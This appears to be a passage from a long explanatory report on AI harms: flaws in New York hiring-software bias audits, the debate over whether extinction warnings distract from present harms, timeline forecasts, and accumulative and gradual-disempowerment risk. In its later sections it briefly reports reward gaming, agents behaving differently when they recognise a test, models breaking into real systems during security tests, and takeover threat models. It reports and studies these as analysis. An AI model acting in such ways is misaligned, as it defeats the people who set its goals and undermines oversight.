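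Employers also have a reason to conclude that they aren't covered. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiffs.

The audits that do appear often lack basic data. In Gerchick and colleagues' collection, 83% reported that they did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and several were missing this information for most of them. If a group has A known applicants, of whom S passed, and another x applicants of unknown race all belong to that group, its true selection rate lies somewhere between:

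S/(A + x) and (S + x)/(A + x)

Suppose 25 of 100 known Black applicants passed, and the white selection rate is 30%. The published ratio of the two rates would be 0.83. If another 100 applicants gave no race, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.42, if all of them were Black and failed, to 2.08, if all of them were Black and passed. Both extremes are unlikely. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might fall below 0.8 in the worst case, and 28% might if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

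Even when an audit's data are complete, they may come from other employers, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose ten employers each screen 100 men and 100 women. Nine of them pass 30 of each, and the tenth, which has set the tool up differently, passes 30 men and 10 women. The ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.93 in the pooled data, and the tenth employer can publish that figure even though its own ratio is 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies had posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to contain results from the same analyses.

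Auditors may use test data when too little real data exists, but some of the test data used had no clear connection to the tool's real effects. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator, which are about equal across groups.

For tools that give scores, the law has auditors count how many people in each group score above the median. Employers usually set their own cut-off, which may be far higher. With 100 men and 100 women, the results could look like this:

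| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median (what the audit counts) | 52 | 48 | 0.92 |
| In the top ten (who gets an interview) | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |

The software may also have changed since the audit. An employer can rely on an audit for up to a year, and vendors can update a model many times in that period. The audits generally didn't give a version number, so when a tool's results changed between 2023 and 2024, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was a change to the tool or a different set of applicants.

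Local Law 144 covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit under it would not detect the age and disability discrimination that the plaintiffs allege in Mobley v. Workday.

The published results are easy to misread. In the 13 distinct reports collected for *Null Compliance*, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both findings can be true because a report contains many ratios. Those 13 reports contained about 30 each, and if every ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 71% of reports would contain at least one that did. A report full of high ratios is therefore not a reason to trust a tool, and any low ratio in it is a reason to investigate.

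### Do the duties cost too much?

Technology companies warned that Colorado's original law would impose heavy costs and drive firms away from the state (Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*). Fixed costs do burden small companies most. A $30,000 audit would cost 30 cents per applicant for an employer that screens 100,000 applicants, but $100 per applicant for one that screens 300.

Such duties could increase discrimination if they discourage employers from using tools that are fairer than people. In the mortgage study described earlier, online lenders' algorithms discriminated 40% less than face-to-face lenders. New York requires employers to publish impact ratios for their hiring software but not for their human recruiters, which gives employers who worry about exposing bias a reason to return to human screening.

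The usual reply is that employers are already liable for discrimination, with or without AI, so they should already be paying most of the cost of testing their tools. Lawyers for employers give similar advice. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) stresses that liability will outlast the federal guidelines. In *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026), experts say employers should not treat the federal retreat as permission to stop checking.

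Existing law already prohibits discrimination, but it mostly works after the harm is done, and only if someone can prove it. New rules that require employers to test their systems and publish the results create evidence that an applicant could never collect herself. This helps applicants and is expensive for employers with something to hide. It also costs honest employers money, particularly if the required audit measures the wrong thing and they have to run a proper test as well.

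Neither side has good figures on deterrence. The small number of audits in New York could mean that employers gave up useful tools to avoid the law, as its critics would predict, or that they kept the tools and decided the law did not apply. Gerchick and colleagues recommend requiring employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a covered tool. That would make missing audits easier to spot, but it would not reveal tools that employers had decided were not covered.

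## Does concern about future AI distract from present harms?

Many researchers who study algorithmic bias argue that warnings about human extinction draw money, attention and legal effort away from people whom AI systems are already hurting. Others reply that even a small chance of extinction deserves priority, especially if far more capable AI is only a few years away. Experiments on public opinion have found no consistent sign of distraction. There is less evidence on funding and law, and it is mixed.

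### The case against talking about extinction

The argument that concern about future AI distracts from present harms starts from limited resources, since legislators can pass only so many laws on technology and foundations have fixed budgets. Joy Buolamwini, whose research exposed high error rates for darker-skinned women in commercial face-analysis software, argued in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". If a parliamentary committee has time for only one AI bill, that bill may require safety tests for models nobody has built yet instead of audits for hiring software.

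Other critics stress who is responsible. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the harms are already here and result from what people and companies do with automated systems. They argued that a story about a machine escaping human control hides those choices by blaming the machine. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in Scientific American that year.

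The critics also suspect the companies' motives. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In their view, such a warning commits the companies to little, makes their products sound enormously powerful, and makes the executives look like the people best placed to control them. Rules for future superintelligence also wouldn't affect the companies' current business, while a duty to publish bias audits would. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, treats the power of a few large technology companies as the central problem. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded it, called the talk of extinction a "ghost story" that hijacks attention.

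Suspicion about the companies' motives is a good reason not to rely on their word, but the danger could still be real. The suspicion also doesn't fit everyone who gives the warning. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers, and some of the most worried researchers want a pause in development, which would cost the companies a great deal.

### The case for putting extreme risks first

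A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the larger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. A 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, and no documented harm in hiring, lending or welfare comes close to that.

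A foundation can't use this calculation alone to decide where to spend its next million dollars. The benefit of the spending is the size of the loss multiplied by the reduction in its probability, and nobody knows how large that reduction would be. If the money lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives on average. If it lowers the chance by one in a billion, it saves eight, and if it funds research that helps companies build dangerous models sooner, it does harm. An audit that keeps a welfare office from ruining 500 families has a smaller possible benefit but a much more predictable one. Someone can therefore prefer the audit because they doubt the probability estimates, even if they accept this way of calculating benefits.

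Philosophers also dispute how likely the disaster is. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a common argument that advanced AI systems would seize power over people because power is useful for almost any goal. He replies that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. For the argument to work, AI systems would have to care so little about anything else that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity.

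Thorstad grants that AI systems sometimes pursue the wrong goal. One program, rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. But he thinks language models understand instructions too well for such mistakes to grow into catastrophes. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused. That is weak evidence, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and what a model says in conversation may differ from what it does as an agent carrying out a task. His logical argument is stronger. The fact that power is useful does not by itself show that AI would take it regardless of the consequences.

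### How soon could much more capable AI arrive?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its AI 2027 scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier in a November 2026 update. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed.

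Most of the change comes from a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. METR combined the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen by about 29 points a year, up from about 15, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR's central estimate is that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, though other assumptions give 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI's own help accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI's help would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. In August, even their most aggressive model gave a chance below 4% of this happening by November.

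Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely accepts METR's findings but thinks people have concluded too much from them. METR studied the automation of AI research. A system that excels at AI research might still lack the data to master other fields, and METR's report contains no evidence on this.

He also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR concluded that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain it, but did not rule out growth in the computing power used for experiments. If that grew at twice its usual rate, it could speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 without any additional help from AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times faster with AI. Tadepalli calculates that at even a sevenfold gain, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI put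 a similar choice to its own researchers, the median answer was 40%, which he converts to a gain of about 1.3 times. But OpenAI asked them to compare its newest models with an older one, GPT-5.2, so 1.3 understates the gain over having no AI.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks suggest that models can succeed 80% of the time on tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as those Google observed. Real work is messier than a benchmark with clear goals and checkable answers.

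Past forecasts have missed in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a wider range of forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months and found that most people, including AI researchers and forecasters with excellent records, had expected too little progress.

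A forecast for 2027 that relies so heavily on one company's data could easily be wrong by years, but doubts about it are not evidence that such AI is decades away. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of an AI takeover within a year. The EU's duties for hiring software start in December 2027, so superhuman AI researchers could conceivably arrive before employers have to comply.

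### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other worries?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group in each experiment read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the tone the same across groups, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

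Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, such as bias and job losses, compared with the control group.

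| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment to measure it | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 result fits the distraction claim. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After correction for the number of tests, the −0.42 result just missed the usual threshold for significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Of the six results, only the +0.18 remained clearly significant. People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

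This is good evidence that reading about doom does not make people stop worrying about bias. But the participants read five headlines once, while the critics are worried about years of coverage. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, whereas a foundation that spends more on one has less to spend on the other. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes was more cautious than the article's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

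Worry about one danger of AI may even increase worry about others, as *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues. The +0.18 is weak evidence for this. Worry about present harms could also increase worry about future ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners against extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

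### Money and legislation

The Ford Foundation increased its grants to two organisations that work on present harms after interest in extinction risk surged in spring 2023, when any diversion of funding should have appeared. In 2021 it gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, almost four times as much per year. Its support for Gebru's research institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

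These grants make a sudden collapse in funding implausible. They don't rule out a slower loss, because foundations plan months ahead and nobody knows what the two organisations would have received without news coverage of extinction risk. Changes in public interest are just as hard to interpret, because Google searches for algorithmic bias rose after spring 2023, but so did interest in AI generally.

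The policy record is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as extreme risks, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Two days later, at Britain's AI Safety Summit, three of the four discussions of risk covered subjects related to extreme dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to problems such as bias. Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

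The EU is a harder case for those who see no conflict. Its rules for general-purpose models, which include extra duties on large-scale risks, began to apply in August 2025, while it postponed the duties for hiring and credit software by 16 months. The critics would predict that order, although delays in writing technical standards are a simpler explanation. In the United States, the largest recent losses of protection have other evident causes. The Trump administration objects to the legal concept of disparate impact, and companies in Colorado complained about costs.

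### What 272 experts consider most dangerous

If attention is limited, specialists might help rank the risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds from September to November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own.

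The survey covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity of only those they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

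Assuming no new precautions, the experts on average gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, 21.0% from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% from the centralisation of power. They then assumed governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, with precautions |
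|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% |
| Environmental harm | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% |
| Power centralisation | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 7% |
| Discrimination | Between 5% and 10% |

The first five are the only risks that stayed above 10%. People who object to talk of extinction have long been concerned about three of them, environmental harm, inequality and the centralisation of power. The experts rated AI with conflicting goals, the usual threat in extinction scenarios, slightly below inequality. Discrimination ranked lower, but the chance of a catastrophe within five years is a poor measure of a harm that mostly consists of many separate unfair decisions.

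The percentages are probably much too high. The $100 billion threshold is low for a catastrophe. Nvidia alone lost nearly six times that in market value on one day in January 2025, though the experts may not have counted falls in share prices. In forecasting tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The percentages are also hard to compare across harms, since a million deaths and a permanent worldwide dictatorship both count as catastrophic.

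The panel was partly self-selected. Some experts nominated themselves, and only 20% of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey. People who choose to study a risk tend to find it alarming, and here they rated their own specialities. The experts gave even exposure to toxic content at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with precautions in place, which suggests some were reluctant to enter very small numbers. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so their ranking can't be used to determine where additional money would do the most good.

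### Four questions behind two labels

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in 2020 that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" run together four separate questions:

- **Capabilities:** does the concern involve systems like today's, or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** will the effects come soon, or far in the future?
- **Certainty:** do researchers understand the risk well, or is it speculative?
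- **Extremity:** does the concern include harms of every size, or only the very largest?

Harms involving advanced AI are not necessarily distant, though people often assume they are. Two current disputes illustrate this.

| | Did Workday's software discriminate? | Will AI surpass top experts before 2028? |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Screening tools already in use | Systems that nobody is known to have built |
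| Impacts | In the past, if the allegations are true | Within about a year, if the forecast is right |
| Certainty | A familiar kind of harm, not established in this case | An extrapolation without a precedent |
| Extremity | Lost job opportunities, possibly for thousands of people | Possibly the whole of humanity |

The two disputes differ most in how capable the AI is and how extreme the harm could be. They differ much less in timing, because superhuman AI could start having effects before Mobley v. Workday is over. Other concerns fit neither label. The centralisation of power involves existing systems, but its worst effects could be extreme and take decades to appear, so it is an example of accumulative risk, which builds up through many smaller harms.

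The two camps may disagree most about certainty. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used LLMs to extract the premises behind the opinions of guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. Optimists and pessimists about extinction and jobs disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure.

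Guests on one podcast are a narrow sample, and some critics of extinction talk also object on moral grounds, because poor people and minorities bear so many of the present harms. Still, whether someone sees attention to extinction as a distraction will depend heavily on whether they put the chance of it at 10% or near zero. Better evidence about the risk would probably do more to settle the dispute than another survey about attention.

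University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends looking for actions that would help across a range of possible futures. Requiring AI developers to admit outside auditors is a plausible example, since auditors with access to a model can test it for both bias and dangerous capabilities. The FRONTIER Act would stop American states from imposing new requirements of this kind, to the disadvantage of both those concerned about present harms and those concerned about future AI.

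## Could present harms grow into a catastrophe?

People who connect present harms with a future catastrophe may mean that lost jobs, biased decisions and concentrated power could together cause a disaster. Or they may mean only that today's failures resemble those of much more capable AI, so that studying a biased hiring tool can teach something about controlling a superintelligence. The causal claim describes a projected risk, and the evidence for it weakens with each step towards disaster. The resemblance is easier to establish, though only in part.

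### Many small disruptions or one decisive event

Philosophers have usually pictured an AI catastrophe as a single event. In a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone because people might switch it off and their bodies contain useful material. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this kind of danger decisive and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar in that individually minor emissions may add up to serious harm.

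The shock that finally causes a catastrophe can be modest. Suppose a country can get through a 14-day blackout when people trust official advice, hospitals have spare staff and the government can borrow money. If distrust, staff cuts and debt each take four days off that, the country can cope with only two days, so a three-day blackout is enough to cause a disaster.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and constant surveillance have destroyed much of people's trust in one another and in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people ignore the officials trying to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

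Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. But although the pandemic showed that a disruption can spread worldwide, it isn't evidence that the world can't recover from one. Much of the damage in her story also comes from the cyberattack and the wars. Discrimination makes the crisis worse but does not itself end civilisation, and she accepts that some social harms have no existential implications.

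### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow route to catastrophe that needs no final shock. In their account, economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also can't function without people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this less obvious reason may matter more. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey an order to fire on a crowd.

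If AI systems could do all this work better and more cheaply, that reason would disappear, even if elections continued. Companies would replace people because their competitors did, and governments would do the same to keep up with rival states. No AI system would have to seize power or malfunction for this to happen.

In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say in what happens. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe in itself, and think it could plausibly end in extinction.

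The argument is hard to test. In a simplified model presented with it, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. So rising wages would not refute the argument, and today's data can't do much to confirm its prediction either.

### From lost jobs to weak institutions

The 2025 paper *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* breaks gradual loss of control into a sequence of events that begins with AI displacing human labour. The following chain also starts there, and draws on Kasirzadeh and on Kulveit and colleagues.

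1. AI replaces a large share of paid work. AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some occupations, but mass job loss is a projected risk.
2. The lost wages become profits for the owners of a few companies. The concentration of chips and share ownership is well documented, but a large shift of income caused by AI is still a projection.
3. Governments collect less tax from wages and come to rely on AI companies for revenue. Economic models support the loss of revenue. The reliance on AI companies is a projection.
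4. Governments pay less attention to citizens whose work and taxes they no longer need. This is a projection based mainly on an analogy with countries that live off oil.
5. A financial crash or cyberattack strikes, and the weakened government can't repair the damage, or has no reason to. Nobody has observed this step, and it is the most speculative of the five.

The third step follows from how most countries tax. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), about a third of what a company spends on a worker goes to the government, while profits are taxed much less. Suppose an employee costs $60,000 a year, including $20,000 in taxes. If software does her job for almost nothing and the government takes 15% of the extra profit, it collects $9,000. That profit would have to more than double to replace the lost $20,000. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models this effect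 for the 27 European Union countries and finds that public deficits worsen as labour's share of income falls. However, output and wages rise in its baseline, so it is evidence of a strain on public finances but not of a fall in living standards.

A government that runs a deficit but still gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages depends on its citizens and has a strong reason to protect those wages. It becomes less dependent on workers only if it replaces the lost wage taxes with taxes on AI companies, which many people propose as the solution.

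The fourth step relies on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have weaker democracy and fewer civil liberties. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse". Rulers who can rely on oil revenue have less need of an educated, productive population, and AI might reduce that need even further.

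*Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use, overstates the analogy by describing most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose citizens enjoy generous public services but have little say in how they are governed. Their situation is closer to the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Norway is a better counterexample, because it was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. Strong institutions may therefore survive a change in the source of government revenue. But every country so far, including Norway, has needed its people to work, so no past case fully tests the argument.

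A chain of this kind is also less likely than any of its steps. To illustrate, if each of the five steps had a 50% chance of following from the ones before, the whole chain would have a 3% chance. At 80% each, the chance would be 33%. Other chains could lead to a similar end, so a low probability for this one would not mean that accumulative risk is low overall.

### Would societies correct themselves?

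In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. In his view, they treat people as onlookers while society heads towards disaster. History suggests that people fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

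Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government keeps tight control over the technology. He expects some countries to restrict AI, some to embrace it and some to suffer violent conflict over it. This is an argument against a smooth, worldwide decline, but the prospect of violent conflict is still worrying.

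In 2026, politicians and business people in the United States began responding with proposals that included a federal charge on each token AI companies process, a 10% surcharge to support displaced workers and a 3% levy on AI companies' revenue. Some present harms have also been corrected. Australia cancelled the debts that Robodebt had wrongly created, and the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. Both corrections took years and came too late for many families.

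They also depended on courts, parliaments, journalists and voters, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could weaken these institutions. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If software can do their jobs, the employer loses little by letting them stay out. A popular uprising can succeed when soldiers refuse to suppress it, but a government with autonomous weapons might not need the soldiers' cooperation.

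A remedy can also replace one weakness with another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The payments replace lost wages, but citizens now depend on the government for their living, and the government no longer depends on them for revenue. AI companies could also use their wealth to influence the rules, as tobacco companies did for decades.

Jedlička accepts part of this. He warns that past recoveries may give a false sense of safety, because the societies that failed to recover no longer exist to serve as examples. The disagreement is largely about timing. People have the most power to resist while employers and governments still need them, so an early reaction could prevent the later steps, but the same reaction twenty years later might achieve nothing.

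### Why slow harms are easy to miss

People can react early only if they notice the problem. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that safety work tends to underestimate harms that develop over a long history of use, because it focuses on vivid catastrophes, single answers and identifiable incidents. They call this trajectory neglect.

They give three reasons why slow harms are harder to see:

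- They lack a striking moment. If a chatbot gives instructions for making a weapon, anyone can copy and inspect the answer. If a user gradually loses confidence in her own judgement, no single answer need look wrong.
- Their cause is unclear. A person who becomes more isolated while using a chatbot may be isolated because of it, or may use it because he is isolated.
- They are hard to measure. Researchers have to decide what to track, for how long and compared with what, and an average can hide serious harm to a few people.

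Repeated decisions can have the same problem. Suppose a woman has to pass ten automated screenings over her career, and at each one she is 95% as likely to pass as an equally good man. Every screening easily satisfies the four-fifths rule, so an auditor who examined each tool separately would find little to report. But her chance of passing all ten is only about 60% of his, since 0.95 to the tenth power is about 0.60.

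The evidence on whether chatbots cause slow harm is mixed. Li and colleagues cite a three-week study in which repeated conversations with a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. They also cite a four-week trial that assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use and found no significant effects from the assignment. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse on some measures, but that could be a cause or a consequence of their heavier use. Other research has found that AI companions make people feel less lonely, at least for a while.

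Li and colleagues argue that being hard to see doesn't make a harm less serious. They don't assume that repeated use is harmful or rank slow harms above existential threats. They want longer studies, but warn that monitoring people's conversations for signs of harm could become a form of surveillance.

### What today's failures can teach

Even if present harms never add up to a catastrophe, they may reveal weaknesses that more capable systems share. The hospital software that predicted patients' costs instead of their medical needs is the clearest case. Developers of much more capable models must also reward something measurable, which may differ from what they want. Grey and Segerie define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies an objective as written while defeating its purpose.

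Greater capability can make these harms worse. Sohl-Dickstein points out in *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk* that much of society relies on people pursuing imperfect targets, and that pursuing them too efficiently often damages the real goal. Suppose a company rewards a customer-service program for each complaint it closes. A weak program solves and closes six an hour. A more capable one finds a way to close complaints without solving them, and closes 60 an hour. Its score is ten times higher, but customers get no help.

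The hospital's software could not change costs to improve its score, and a better model of the same kind would only have predicted them more accurately. Both cases involve a badly chosen target, but an agent can exploit the target through its actions.

Human oversight is another shared weakness. Detectives trusted false facial recognition matches that an hour's checking would have disproved. More capable AI makes checking harder, partly because there is more output to check. A reviewer who needs six minutes for each decision can check 80 in an eight-hour day, or 1% of the output of a system that makes 8,000 a day. The output is also harder to judge. An alibi can disprove a false match, but a reviewer may have no comparable way to test a plan she can't follow.

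*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists five classic problems in AI safety research, including oversight at scale, the gaming of rewards, and coping with conditions that differ from those in training. Amsterdam's welfare model, which looked fair on old applications and biased on new ones, may be an everyday example of the last.

Reliance on shared suppliers creates common failures at both levels. Ten employers that use the same screening model reject the same good applicants. A company that uses one AI system to check another has a similar problem. Two checkers that each independently miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1%, but if the second is a copy of the first with the same blind spots, they will still miss 10%. Developers who plan to have AI supervise AI therefore face a version of the monoculture problem already familiar from hiring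 and finance.

### Where the likeness fails

A biased scoring tool such as COMPAS does not pursue goals. COMPAS did not try to persuade judges to follow its ratings, and such a tool does not resist if a county stops using it. AI agents, however, can act in pursuit of a goal. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models had broken into real systems during security tests while pursuing their assigned tasks.

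This difference limits how far research on biased scores can be applied to agents. An auditor can run the same thousand résumés through a scoring model twice and expect much the same answers. But an agent may try to get around an obstacle in a way its testers never considered, or behave differently if it recognises a test. Auditors can't detect either behaviour by counting results by race or sex.

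Work on preventing catastrophe also has limited lessons for present harms. Even with a perfectly obedient superintelligence, someone would still have to decide whether equal false positive rates across groups matter more than equally reliable flags, because greater intelligence doesn't remove the conflict between them.

Experts disagree about how an advanced system would fail. Sohl-Dickstein thinks a superintelligence is unlikely to cause disaster by relentlessly pursuing one wrong goal. He expects more capable systems to become less coherent and fail unpredictably. If he is right, ordinary accidents may be a better guide to these failures than the story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. An incoherent agent with access to a power grid could still do far more damage than a biased score.

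### Which remedies serve both concerns?

AI ethics researchers, who mostly study present harms, rarely work with AI safety researchers, who concentrate more on the risks of advanced capabilities. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from the two fields. Researchers in both fields worry about opaque systems, results that others can't reproduce and weak governance. Yet 95.4% of the papers did not engage substantially with the other field, and only 59 clearly tried to connect the two. An LLM sorted the papers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is too large for a few mistakes to explain.

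Incident reporting could help both sides, particularly if companies also reported near misses. A regulator could learn from a bank's faulty agent before a similar fault appeared in a more powerful one. Li and colleagues add that users should be able to report a harmful pattern without having to identify one offending answer. But reporting relies on learning from failure, so it can't help after an irreversible catastrophe.

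Outside testing also serves both purposes, though the tests differ. Measuring bias requires many realistic job applications and the settings an employer uses, while testing for dangerous capabilities requires specialists and a secure environment. An inspector at the developer's office may find that a model can write malicious code and still not know what cut-off score a particular employer has set.

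Liability, the legal duty to pay for damage, works better for smaller harms. A court can order a company to compensate a rejected applicant, and the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to test its software. But suppose a product has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. A company with $50 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $50 million, and it has far too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help with large losses, but no insurer could cover the losses from a catastrophe that ended civilisation.

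Limiting concentration among AI suppliers would address several links in the accumulative chain. With more suppliers, fewer organisations would share the same errors, and no single company would have as much influence over a government. But these limits could also increase decisive risk. Sohl-Dickstein notes that releasing models openly spreads power but also makes misuse easier. Ten competing developers may be harder to supervise than two, and each may cut corners to stay ahead.

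Other measures help more with either present harms or catastrophic risk. The right to contest a decision and compensation for victims help people whom existing systems have wronged, but do little to control a superintelligence. Isolated test environments and protection against the theft of powerful models reduce the risks from advanced AI, but don't help a tenant who has been given an unfair score. A pause in training larger models wouldn't change the hiring tools already in use.

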